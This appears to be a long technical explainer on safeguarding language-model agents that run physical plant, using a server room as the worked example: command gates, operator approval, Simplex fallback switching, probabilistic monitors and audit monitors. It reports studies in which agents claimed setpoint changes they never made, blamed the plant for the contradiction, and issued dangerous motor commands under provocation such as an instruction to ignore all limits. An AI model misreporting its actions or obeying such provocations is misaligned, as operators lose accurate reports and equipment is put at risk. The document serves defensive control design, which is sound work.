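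The controlled value reached its band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four temperature runs took 57 to 65 minutes. Both unsuccessful runs began with an unusually warm chamber after other researchers' daytime experiments. One was the run that ended after five refusals. In the other, the agent issued no commands for three hours, although it reported issuing several.

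The trial shows that a gate can confine an agent on real equipment without making it useless. It doesn't show how much damage the gate prevented, since the researchers did no comparison runs without it, and some of the refused chilled-water changes might have been good practice. The refusal rate was high partly because the researchers hid the limits from the agent. Several checks, including those on range, hourly change and waiting time, never refused anything. The check for recent human action also went unused, because nobody changed a setting by hand during the runs.

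### A mirror-coating machine with five layers of control

A gate can also restrict the kinds of action an agent may take. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a language model operate a machine that coats glass with alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, each a few nanometres thick or less. The agent wrote recipes (lists of timed steps), and the machine's control software checked and ran them.

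Five mechanisms in that software limited the agent:

1. The connection for agents does not start unless the site's licence includes it.
2. The agent's access key carries one of three levels of authority. The lowest gives it 12 tools for inspecting the machine, the middle one adds four for checking, uploading, starting and aborting recipes, and the highest adds direct commands to devices.
3. A ceiling for the whole installation can lower the level of every key.
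4. The software compares each incoming command with the level of its key.
5. The machine's interlocks apply to the agent exactly as they apply to the operator's control panels.

The agent in the experiment had a mid-level key, so it could start a recipe but not switch a valve directly. Other rules, including limits on layer thickness, run time and how fast the power could rise, existed only in a written procedure that the operator applied. In the Korean gate, rules like these were written in code.

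Penkov and colleagues also found that a successful reply to a command meant only that the software had accepted the request. If an interlock then blocked the action, the refusal appeared only in the event log, so the caller had to read the device's state afterwards. That check failed once, in the first run, when the power supplies delivered no voltage but the software kept showing an old reading. The agent couldn't see that the coating process had never started. The reading a gate uses to confirm a command should therefore have a timestamp later than the command.

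If the connection breaks during a write, the caller can't know whether the command took effect. The software that linked the agent to the machine automatically repeated interrupted read requests but never write requests, because a second "toggle valve" would undo the first. For the server room, it is better to replace toggle commands with ones like "Chiller 2 on", which does no harm if it arrives twice.

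Nobody deliberately tried to break the five mechanisms, so the experiment provides no evidence of how well they would withstand an attack. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, but the paper lists 16 defects found during the work, several of them in that company's products.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

Writing the limits into the agent's instructions would be simpler than using a gate. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays). The agent mainly analyses data, but it can also move the motors that position samples and detectors.

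Code on the server runs five checks before any motor command goes out. The target must lie within the motor's set limits, the motor must not be touching a limit switch at the end of its travel, a single move must cover no more than half the total range, the speed must be acceptable, and a continuous movement must end within a maximum time.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios meant to produce a dangerous command, such as a request to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They ran each one with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 200 trials in total. With the rules only in the prompt, 15 trials produced a dangerous command, at least one from each model. Nine of these commands were excessively large moves, four had targets out of range, one followed an injected instruction, and one moved several motors at once without the necessary interlock. With the checks in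 code, no dangerous command got through.

A failure rate of 7.5% is a good reason not to rely on a prompt, at least under deliberate provocation. The zero failure rate is less informative than it looks, because code that compares a number with a limit always gives the same result for a given number, whichever model sent it. It confirms that the five checks work for the dangers the researchers thought of.

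The test used a simulated controller for the motors, so it involved no real stage that could stick or overshoot. Refusal was the correct answer in all 200 trials, so a gate that refused every command would also have scored perfectly. A test of the gate's usefulness would have to include legitimate commands and count how many it blocked.

### Asking an operator to approve each write

Some facilities require a person to approve commands before they run. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework for agents that operate complex facilities. The agent first writes a complete plan. Before any step that would change something, the system pauses and shows the operator the plan or the code, which the operator can approve, edit or reject. Analysis that only reads data can continue without approval.

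The Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in California, uses Osprey in its control room. A mistake there can interrupt the beam, which means at least half an hour of lost time and affects dozens of experiments. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* that the site requires an operator's approval for all write access. In their demonstration, the agent wrote and ran a program that moved magnets through 30 positions and back while it measured the size of the beam. Preparing the experiment took minutes instead of the several hours an expert normally needs.

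The demonstration worked, but it included no deliberately faulty programs, so it did not measure how well operators catch errors before approving a program. An operator can judge "set the room to 35 °C" at a glance, but a program that makes dozens of moves needs careful reading, and the time the agent saves makes it tempting to skim.

Frequent commands make approval harder still. At 30 seconds each, checking the 288 daily commands of an agent that acts every five minutes takes 2.4 hours. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator sees one about every three and a half days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. Approval is better suited to rare actions with serious consequences, and automatic checks to everything else. The Advanced Photon Source also uses Osprey, and *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026)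 reports that most of the agent's work there only reads data. Where the agent may write, the software checks its commands against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each.

An approval should also cover exactly one action. Suppose an operator approves stopping a chiller while the room is at 24 °C, but the command goes out 20 minutes later, when the room has reached 28 °C. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target, change and set of conditions, and checking the approval again immediately before the command runs.

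*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics laboratory that traps single charged atoms and molecules, and that blocks commands that break a limit partly by using tokens. No command reaches the equipment without a token that matches the command's exact contents. Software issues most tokens after running the agent's program in a simulation and comparing every operation with the limits for each device, and these tokens work only once. For sensitive actions, a person issues the token and can allow a set number of repeats.

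The laboratory's system stores an approval for each program that passes simulation, so that it doesn't have to repeat the simulation, and these approvals do not expire. If an engineer tightens a limit, a program that passed under the old limit can still run, even if it breaks the new one, until somebody deletes its approval by hand.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

The agent must not be able to change the gate's rules, just as it must not be able to change the watchdog's settings, and it must have no way to bypass the gate. Wang and colleagues run their gate under a separate user account. The agent can reach it only through a restricted connection that doesn't let it open a command line or use someone else's login. The gate logs every decision, and existing entries can't be changed. Because the gas valve and the oven that supplies atoms to the trap are the most hazardous equipment,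 the gate refuses any program that operates the valve, and the agent has no connection to the oven.

Even so, the laboratory kept a route around the gate for its developers during the first deployment. Such routes are common, and each lets commands reach the equipment unchecked. Du and colleagues warn that a script, a notebook or a second agent must not be able to reach the same equipment by another path. In the server room, the PLC should accept remote changes only from the gate and the operators' own stations, and the agent should have no password for either.

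The settings that turn checks on and off need the same protection. Osprey lets operators change its approval rules during operation by typing a short command, for instance to require approval only for selected actions. This is convenient in a control room, but an operator tired of approving commands can loosen the rules in seconds. Limits that guard against damage should change only through a reviewed update by an engineer.

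A second check also helps. In Google's cooling system, local controllers tested each command again after the cloud had approved it. If the server room's PLC has its own fixed limit of 28 °C, a mistake in the gate's configuration cannot raise the setpoint above that limit. The gate must also fail closed, so that no commands pass if its program crashes.

### What a gate lets through

A gate enforces only the rules somebody has written. In the mirror-coating experiment, the agent completed an entire run with no glass in the holder, because no sensor checked for it and no rule required it. Two later runs used a recipe that passed every check, but the calibration data were out of date, so the mirrors' repeating pattern was 20% too thick. The error showed up only in X-ray measurements of the finished mirrors, which the agent then used to reduce it to 2.3% and, in another round, to 0.8%.

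Harmful combinations of setpoints are especially easy to miss. A heater setpoint and a cooling setpoint can each be within limits while the two machines work against each other. With 20 adjustable setpoints, there are 190 pairs to consider, and some hazards involve three or more setpoints. Engineers usually write rules for the combinations that have caused trouble before, so an agent that tries unusual ones may find a harmful combination that operators never encountered and the rules don't cover.

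The gate also depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. Suppose a rule forbids stopping a chiller when the room is above 26 °C, and the thermometer reads 5 °C too low. When the room is at 29 °C, the gate receives a reading of 24 °C and accepts the command. Wrong labels have the same effect. While preparing their experiment, Penkov and colleagues found that the machine's configuration swapped the names of its argon and nitrogen valves. Earlier recipes, which had run only on an emulator, matched the labels but would have used the wrong gas on the real machine. The safety checks could not have detected the error because they relied on the same labels.

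Simulating a command before it runs has a related weakness. In the atom-trapping laboratory, the simulated light detector always reports zero, so the simulation follows only one path through a program that reacts to measurements. A real reading may send the program down a different, unchecked path. The gate is designed to detect and reject such programs, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a differently written version can go undetected.

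Finally, a fixed limit suits only some conditions. Under the heartbeat's timing condition, a chiller stop can safely last up to 9.5 minutes if the room is at 24 °C, but only 3.5 minutes at 27 °C, and less under a heavier load. A fixed limit of five minutes would therefore be too strict at 24 °C and too lenient at 27 °C. A limit that changes with the plant's state avoids this, but the gate then needs a model of how the room warms.

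## When should a simpler controller take over from the agent?

The PLC can check once a minute whether the thermostat could still keep the room below 32 °C if it took over now, instead of enforcing a fixed limit on chiller stops. It leaves the agent in control until shortly before the thermostat could no longer do this, then switches to the thermostat.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described it as a remedy for factories where people were afraid to change the software. In one anecdote, researchers improved a product's yield on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to adopt the change because the last attempt to modify the PLC code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

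Duplicating the controller does not solve this problem. If three computers vote on each output, upgrading one has no effect because the other two outvote it, and upgrading two lets any bug in the new version determine the output. Sha and colleagues therefore allowed the controllers to behave differently, provided each met the same safety requirements. They compared this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which work much less well than a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive.

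A Simplex system has an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler, verified fallback controller, and verified switching logic that decides which of the two controls the plant. In the server room, these are the agent, the thermostat program and a few lines of code in the PLC. In the 1995 design, the unverified program could reach other parts of the system only through the trusted safety unit. That unit could also have priority on the processor, so that a runaway program could not use up the unit's computing time. The team demonstrated the design with a computer that balanced an upside-down pendulum, and invited the audience to add bugs to the control software while it ran. They reported that such changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

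Sha returned to the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarised it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, in which a complex flight controller does the optimising and a secondary one, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

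The safety argument doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller works, so it can apply to a language model that no engineer could verify. Engineers instead verify the thermostat and the switching logic, which are small enough to check.

### The recoverable region

The switching logic needs a boundary below 32 °C. If the PLC waited until the room reached 32 °C, the thermostat would need another 6.5 minutes to restore cooling, and the room would peak at 35.25 °C. Similarly, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up, and it has to start while there is still enough height to complete it.

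*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no limit. The recoverable region is a set of admissible states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant inside that same set indefinitely. A room at 31.9 °C with its chillers off is admissible because the servers are still working, but it is not recoverable.

Because the switching logic checks only at intervals, it has to act before the plant reaches the edge of the region. A common method is to subtract the furthest the plant can move between two checks. For the server room, with one minute between checks, 30 seconds to switch and six minutes to restore cooling:

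takeover temperature = 32 − 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 6) = 28.25 °C

Suppose the room is at 28.2 °C at one check, just below the boundary, and the agent then stops the chillers. At the next check the room is at 28.7 °C, which triggers the switch to the simpler controller, and the temperature peaks at 31.95 °C.

The temperature check also handles a case that the heartbeat alone did not. When the agent crashed nine minutes into a planned ten-minute stop, the room reached 33.25 °C with only the heartbeat in place. With the temperature check, the PLC takes over at minute nine because the room is at 28.5 °C, whether or not the agent has crashed, and the room peaks at 31.75 °C.

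A slower fallback leaves the agent less room to work in.

| Warming with chillers off | Time to restore cooling | Takeover temperature | Longest stop from 24 °C before takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C a minute | 6 minutes | 28.25 °C | 8.5 minutes |
| 0.5 °C a minute | 10 minutes | 26.25 °C | 4.5 minutes |
| 1 °C a minute | 6 minutes | 24.5 °C | 30 seconds |
| 1 °C a minute | 10 minutes | 20.5 °C | None: the room is already too warm |

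If recovery takes ten minutes instead of six, the longest time the agent can stop the chiller falls by almost half. The agent also can't use setpoints above 26 °C, although the command gate permits up to 28 °C, because a room held at 27 °C would trigger the takeover immediately. Much of the energy saving would come from those warmer setpoints.

A company that wants more savings from its agent may do better to speed up recovery after the thermostat takes over than to check the temperature more often. Checking every ten seconds instead of every minute lets the company raise the takeover temperature by only 0.4 °C. Cutting recovery from ten minutes to six, perhaps by always keeping one chiller running, lets it raise the temperature by 2 °C.

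Temperature alone does not describe the room's state. At 30 °C, a room whose chillers started three minutes ago is recoverable, because cooling returns in another three minutes and the temperature peaks at 31.5 °C. If the chillers were off, the same room would reach 33.25 °C. The 28.25 °C boundary is safe because it assumes the chillers are off, but it sometimes takes control from the agent unnecessarily.

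### Returning control to the agent

The agent can resume after the thermostat has cooled the room. If the PLC returned control as soon as the temperature fell below 28.25 °C, an agent that tends to keep the room warm would immediately stop the chillers again. Assuming the thermostat cools the room at 0.5 °C a minute, control would switch back and forth about four times an hour, and the room would come within half a degree of the limit each time.

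The usual remedy is to make the return condition stricter than the takeover condition, a gap that control engineers call hysteresis. The PLC could take over at 28.25 °C but return control only after the room has stayed below 25 °C for 15 minutes. If the agent then repeats its mistake, the room still takes 6.5 minutes to warm from 25 °C to the boundary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) likewise requires the system to be both safe and stable before control returns. A room at 24.9 °C that is warming quickly would not meet that requirement.

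The agent's outputs must also be steady before it takes control. When Sha and colleagues replaced one controller with another, the system first gave the new one live data and monitored its outputs without using them. The new controller took over only once its outputs had settled. A language model may never settle on one exact value, so the PLC could instead require that every setpoint the agent proposes during those 15 minutes passes the command gate and stays within half a degree of the others.

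An open door or a sudden rise in server load can warm the room and trigger a takeover even when the agent has made no mistake. The PLC can therefore apply the same rule as for a short loss of contact, returning control to the agent automatically after the first takeover and requiring a manual reset after a second on the same day.

### Fixed boundary, look-ahead or predicted probability

The 28.25 °C boundary is the simplest kind of trigger because engineers calculate it in advance and the PLC only has to compare two numbers. For plants with many interacting quantities, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives the switching conditions automatically from a barrier certificate, a mathematical proof that the fallback controller never lets the plant cross from safe states into unsafe ones. Checking these conditions takes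 little computing power. The drawback of a fixed boundary is that it has to assume the fastest warming that could occur, even on a quiet night.

A look-ahead avoids this by predicting from present conditions. In its simplest form, the PLC measures the warming rate r with the chillers off and lets the agent continue only while

present temperature + 7.5 × r < 32 °C

If the room warms by only 0.25 °C a minute, the agent can keep control up to about 30.1 °C. If the load doubles the usual warming rate to 1 °C a minute, the agent has to give up control at 24.5 °C. A limit based on the measured rate can be too high, because the load can rise just after the measurement.

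*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes switching logic that checks each command before it is carried out, together with a sequence of fallback commands that would follow. If the whole sequence is safe, the system carries out the command and stores the sequence. Otherwise, it follows the last sequence that passed. Nobody has to verify the fallback controller in advance, because the logic checks each of its plans before relying on it. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The check takes time, so such a system needs a stored plan to follow when the calculation runs late.

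Another approach is to estimate the chance of a violation from past behaviour. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The program counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, a probability of 16.85%. The program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

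Suppose that whenever the server room is warm and the chillers are off, each minute brings a 27% chance that the agent restarts them in time, a 3% chance that it lets the room pass the point of no return, and a 70% chance that nothing changes. The chance that the episode ends badly is 3 ÷ (27 + 3) = 10%, so the PLC would take over if it required at least a 95% chance of a safe outcome. The calculation has to cover a limited period, such as one episode or the next hour, because over an unlimited time even a tiny risk per episode makes failure nearly certain, and the PLC would never let the agent run.

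Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on seven scenarios in a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. At a threshold of 30%, the monitor warned before every violation and raised no false alarms on safe drives. But in three of the scenarios, the warning came less than a second ahead on average. In one of them the average was 0.01 seconds, shorter than the 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to run its calculation. At a threshold of 50%, the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 75%. At 70%, warnings came as much as 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate rose to 100%.

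They also monitored a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the robot | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the robot | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model in its prompt | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe behaviour, mainly because it stopped the robot from doing most things. This would be less of a problem in a server room, where the thermostat keeps controlling the temperature after the agent stops. The warning let the robot do far more of its work, but it depends on the model following it, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

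The probabilities are also rough. The researchers learned each one from 30 recorded runs, but they calculated that certifying an estimate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would take at least 185 runs for the driving scenarios and 530 for the robot. Some robot tasks would need about 100,000 runs.

A predicted probability is therefore better used as an early warning than for the final decision. When the predicted chance of staying safe is low, the PLC could alert an operator or stop the agent from switching off more chillers, while the fixed boundary or the look-ahead still determines when the thermostat takes over.

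### Propose, simulate, check and try again

Researchers at Imperial College London have built systems that give the agent several chances to correct itself before a fallback takes over. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, a validator checks the simulated result of each proposed action against the limits, and the model receives the reason for any failure before it tries again.

One test used diagrams of plant states joined by permitted transitions. The model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation, and it could retry up to five times if a validator rejected its proposal. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a route, on average in under five seconds. A small Llama model running locally succeeded in only 30% of cases on the largest diagrams and took up to 37 seconds on average. It often repeated routes that the validator had already rejected, despite instructions not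 to. The test shows what retries can achieve, but not that the task needs a language model, because an ordinary search algorithm finds such a route every time.

The other test was the two-heater experiment, in which a fan constantly cooled one heater and the model had to keep the pair's average temperature steady. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 missed the target by an average of 1.03 °C, compared with 0.76 °C for a conventional controller. Each decision took an average of 34 seconds and as long as 73, compared with an average of 12 seconds on the emulated heaters. The researchers attribute the difference to the retries. During each retry, the real heaters kept running on the previous command, so the new readings no longer matched the model's predictions.

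The experiment also showed why the prediction should come from a separate simulation. When the model calculated the heaters' temperature itself, its answer was 3.3 °C too high after only 30 seconds.

Neither test used the fallback policy or the person meant to take over when the attempts run out. Instead, the system kept the model's last proposed route in the diagram test and applied the best action found so far in the heater test.

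Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, extended the method to two simulated plants, one that mixes liquids from several tanks and another that is a stirred chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. When ordinary software detected a fault, one language-model agent chose a target state for the plant and another chose the pumps, valves or setpoints to reach it. A simulation and a rule-based validator then checked the plan. In the reactor tests, a hard-coded fallback policy took over when the agents exceeded the five-retry limit.

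| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant: failed pump, blockage or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing plant: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing plant: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

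The paper's own totals for the mixing plant are ten runs higher for each model, perhaps because they include the fault-free trials. The average run took 33 to 41 seconds on the mixing plant and 43 to 52 seconds on the reactor.

Retries helped when a model made a slip, but not when it misunderstood the problem. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries per run and always found safe setpoints, while GPT-4o-mini never recovered from a rejected first proposal. When the main pump in the mixing plant was weakened, GPT-4o-mini switched on every device it needed but often switched on the faulty pump too. Both are small models, and a stronger one might do better. But the simulation can only test plans against faults that somebody has already modelled.

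Vyas and colleagues counted every run that ended in the fallback as a failure, even if the plant kept operating. That is a fair way to judge the agents, but they do not report how well the fallback controlled the plant. Timing is also a concern, because in the fouling run they illustrate, the reactor had passed its nominal safety threshold, with cooling at full output, before the agents reduced the feed and brought the temperature down.

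The design should therefore combine a retry limit with a recoverable-region check. In the server room, 52 seconds of deliberation warms the room by less than half a degree, so the agent usually has time to try again. But if the room reaches 28.25 °C during the second attempt, the PLC should switch to the thermostat immediately instead of waiting for the remaining three attempts.

### Where the guarantee fails

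Even when the switching logic works as intended, the proof that the room stays below 32 °C is valid only if its assumptions are true. The 28.25 °C boundary is based on the assumption that the room warms by at most 0.5 °C a minute. If new servers raise this to 1 °C and nobody updates the PLC, the room can reach 35.75 °C. If the warming rate is still 0.5 °C a minute but recovery takes ten minutes instead of the assumed six, for instance because a chiller has broken down, the room can reach 34 °C.

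A thermometer that reads 2 °C too low has the same effect as a boundary set 2 °C too high, so the room can again reach 34 °C. If the thermometer's error is known to be at most half a degree, the engineer can lower the boundary to 27.75 °C. No margin is large enough for a sensor that drifts without limit, so the engineer must add a second sensor to detect the drift.

The fallback must also work from whatever state the agent leaves the equipment in. Many chillers cannot restart for several minutes after a stop, to protect the compressor. Suppose this delay is five minutes and the agent has just stopped all four chillers with the room at 26 °C, well below the boundary. If the agent does nothing more, the PLC takes over about five minutes later, when the delay has expired, and the thermostat can control the temperature. But if the agent restarts the chillers and stops them again just before the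 takeover, the delay begins again, and the room can reach 34.5 °C. The engineer can lower the boundary by 2.5 °C to 25.75 °C, or prevent the agent from stopping more than two chillers at once.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee requires both the switching logic and the thermostat to run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee. This is another reason to keep them in the PLC and off the agent's server.

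It is less clear how far the idea extends beyond physical limits. Yu and colleagues call it an open question how to adapt such concepts to language models, which fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware. The cause of a failure hardly matters for the room's temperature, because the PLC measures the temperature and the thermostat can correct it. But if an agent deletes a maintenance record, temperature readings will not show the harm, and no fallback controller can reverse it.

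Some recent systems for language models use a similar structure anyway. *GURU* (2026) places a rules engine between learned agents and validated calculation programs. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, also separates the model from an independent evaluator, but states that it does not provide the formal guarantees of a verified switching system. Those guarantees come from the proof about the fallback, and a rules engine without such a proof is closer to a command gate.

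A plant should monitor the assumptions as well as the temperature. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a learned controller keep control only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold. In the server room, the PLC could measure how quickly the room warms during each chiller stop and how long cooling takes to return after each restart. If the room warms faster than 0.5 °C a minute, or cooling takes longer than six minutes to return, the PLC should give control to the thermostat until an engineer has recalculated the boundary.

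## How can an agent that contradicts itself or the plant be detected?

Handing control to the thermostat protects the servers, but people also act on what an agent tells them. An operator who reads a false "chillers restarted" message may tell the engineer to turn back while the room is still warming. The heartbeat, the watchdog and the command gate would not detect the false message, because the agent is running normally and has sent no command to check. Detecting it requires an audit monitor, an independent process that compares the agent's messages and actions with separately recorded evidence from the plant.

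### Four kinds of inconsistency

| What disagrees | Example in the server room | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report and its actions | It reports starting chiller 2, but has sent no start command | The PLC's record of commands |
| Its plan and its command | It plans to cool the room before a hot afternoon, then raises the setpoint from 24 to 26 °C | A comparison of the two before the command runs |
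| Its answers to the same question | With identical readings, it approves a ten-minute chiller stop twice and rejects it once | Asking several times |
| Its picture of the plant and physical measurement | Its plan assumes a room at 24 °C, but a second thermometer reads 28 °C | Other sensors and physical calculations |

Each of these contradictions can occur without the others. For example, an agent can give the same answer every time, act on it and describe it accurately, but the answer can still be wrong because a thermometer is faulty.

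The agent can attach a short forecast to each command, such as "room temperature down 1 °C within 30 minutes", which is easier to check against sensor readings than a plan written in ordinary sentences. The monitor can reject a command that contradicts its forecast, such as one that raises the heating setpoint when the forecast is for a cooler room. After 30 minutes, it can compare the forecast with the thermometer reading. One missed forecast is weak evidence of a fault, because somebody may have left a door open, but repeated misses suggest that the agent has an incorrect model of the room.

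### False reports in the Korean live runs

At least four of Joo and Kim's 14 live runs contained false reports. In the worst case, the agent was supposed to warm the test chamber but issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five setpoint changes it had not made and gave read-back values for four of them. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant.

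The researchers' program prompted the agent every ten minutes, giving it roughly 19 opportunities to correct itself. The agent kept answering, so a heartbeat check would have passed. Its lack of commands would not have looked odd either, because an agent that has reached its target has no reason to send any.

Joo and Kim also measured how many of the agents' factual claims were unsupported. Two language models checked the claims in each reply against the prompt and any tool output from the same turn. For GLM-5.2, a large model that a plant can run on its own servers, 24% to 68% of the claims in each run were unsupported. Many of these were statements about the plant in turns when the agent had called no tool. For OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, which read plant data in every turn, 4% to 19% were unsupported.

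An unsupported claim can still be true, such as when the agent repeats a correct reading from an earlier turn. The two judges agreed closely on which runs were worse (a correlation of 0.98), but their agreement on individual turns fell just below the researchers' threshold. One judge, gpt-5.6-sol, scored its own runs. It also did only the dew-point task, while GLM-5.2 did both tasks. Still, the two ranges do not overlap, so some of the difference is probably real.

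Putting the current readings in every prompt seemed to reduce unsupported claims. In two GLM-5.2 runs with the readings, 31% to 38% of claims lacked support, compared with 47% to 59% in runs with the same setting but without them. How much the readings contributed is hard to tell, because the two runs were also shorter and the program asked again whenever the agent answered without calling a tool. Part of the improvement is also automatic, since a claim that repeats a number from the prompt counts as supported.

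### A drifting sensor in a timber dryer

The Korean agents contradicted correct data. In the simulated timber dryer at the Swedish institute RISE, the data itself was wrong because the humidity sensor was drifting, and no model noticed. Elektroniktidningen, the Swedish electronics magazine that reported the test, does not name the models, give the number of runs or explain the limits on the agents' actions. The result therefore shows that agents can miss a drift, but not how often.

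Drift is hard to spot because the control system compensates for it. Suppose the server room's thermometer starts out accurate, but its reading falls a further 0.1 °C below the real temperature each day. The thermostat keeps the reading at 24 °C, so the room warms by 0.1 °C a day. After 30 days the room is at 27 °C, but a graph of the readings is still flat. An agent that sees only this thermometer cannot detect the problem, however well it reasons. Joakim Eriksson, who built the RISE simulator, told Elektroniktidningen that an agent is exactly as good as what its tools let it see.

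RISE is working on ways to give agents more context, such as where a sensor sits, what unit it uses and which values are reasonable there. A temperature of 50 °C may be normal in a timber dryer but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. The work is part of the OTTO project, which runs until April 2029 and includes pilots in production, according to *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), a page from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funds the project.

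Joo and Kim tested how far such context helps on nine tasks built from the Korean plant's records. Agents first received only the names, units and quality flags of the measurements, then a text that also described each sensor's known faults and how the machines affect one another. The share of trials in which agents avoided the most tempting misjudgement rose from 60.5% to 80.2%. The gain was largest in three tasks whose answers the text stated. In the two diagnosis tasks whose lessons weren't in the text, the share rose by 13 percentage points in one and fell by 3 in the other. A text written in advance can include known faults, such as a sensor that always reads high, but not faults that develop later, such as a sensor that started drifting last week.

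### Recording commands at the equipment

An audit monitor for the server room uses a record that the agent cannot alter. For every change, the PLC stores the time on its own clock, the tag, the old and new values, the sender and the value read back afterwards. The monitor runs on a different computer from the agent and reads this record directly from the PLC.

The record has to come from the equipment because some changes bypass the agent's software. One of the real incidents in Joo and Kim's tests was a series of setpoint changes from outside the agent's server. A log of the agent's commands would not have contained them.

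The monitor must not accept the agent's account as confirmation. In the run where the agent reported five changes that never happened, a monitor that relied on the reported read-back values would have approved four. Asking the agent to check its work would not have settled whether the changes were real, since it attributed contradictory evidence to a fault in the plant. The monitor should also use different data sources from the agent. If both read temperatures from one database and a value there freezes, a false report will look correct. Joo and Kim likewise conclude that the record of what was done should be the command gate's log, not the agent's account.

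### Matching claims to records

The comparison is simplest if the gate returns a random receipt code for each command it carries out and the agent has to quote that code whenever it reports a change. Although a model can easily invent a plausible temperature, it is very unlikely to invent a code that matches any code the gate has issued.

| The agent's report | The PLC's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
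| "14:02, setpoint changed to 25 °C" | 14:02, setpoint 24 → 25 °C, read back as 25 °C | The report is correct |
| "14:20, setpoint changed to 25.5 °C, read back as 25.5 °C" | No command | The agent reported a change it did not make |
| "14:40, chiller 2 started" | 14:40, start command, but the motor draws no current | The agent sent the command, but the chiller did not start |
| Nothing | 14:50, chiller 3 stopped | Someone or something else may have stopped it |

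The monitor found the fault in chiller 2 by measuring the motor's current instead of relying on a status message. Operators of the Korean plant learned from experience that the air-drying unit could cycle abnormally while a status flag showed normal operation.

The unexplained stop of chiller 3 could be harmless. In one of Joo and Kim's recorded incidents, the unit's own automatic control stopped the drying rotor twice outside its schedule, which looked like a fault. The monitor needs a list of such automatic actions, or it will attribute them to the agent. It also needs to check each command in the record against the agent's reports, to find commands that the agent sent but did not report.

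Agents also write sentences such as "the cooling is responding well", which have no receipt code. Another language model can compare these sentences with the data. Its verdicts can help a person choose which runs to review, but the Korean judges' weaker agreement on individual turns suggests that such verdicts shouldn't be used to remove an agent from control of the plant.

### Energy and mass balances

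Physical laws provide a check on claims about the whole plant. Heat from the servers either leaves with the cooling water or warms the room:

server power = heat removed by the water + heat stored in the room

Suppose the servers use 100 kW, almost all of which becomes heat. Water flows through the air coolers at 4 kg a second and leaves 6 °C warmer than it entered. Each kilogram absorbs about 4.2 kJ per degree, so the water removes 4 × 4.2 × 6 ≈ 101 kW. This is close to the servers' power use, which supports a report that the cooling is working.

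If the water warms by only 1 °C, it removes about 17 kW, and the other 83 kW must be heating the room. With no cooling, 100 kW warms this room by 0.5 °C a minute, so 83 kW should warm it by about 0.42 °C a minute. If the thermometer shows that rise, the measurements agree and the cooling has failed. If it stays at 24 °C, at least one instrument is wrong.

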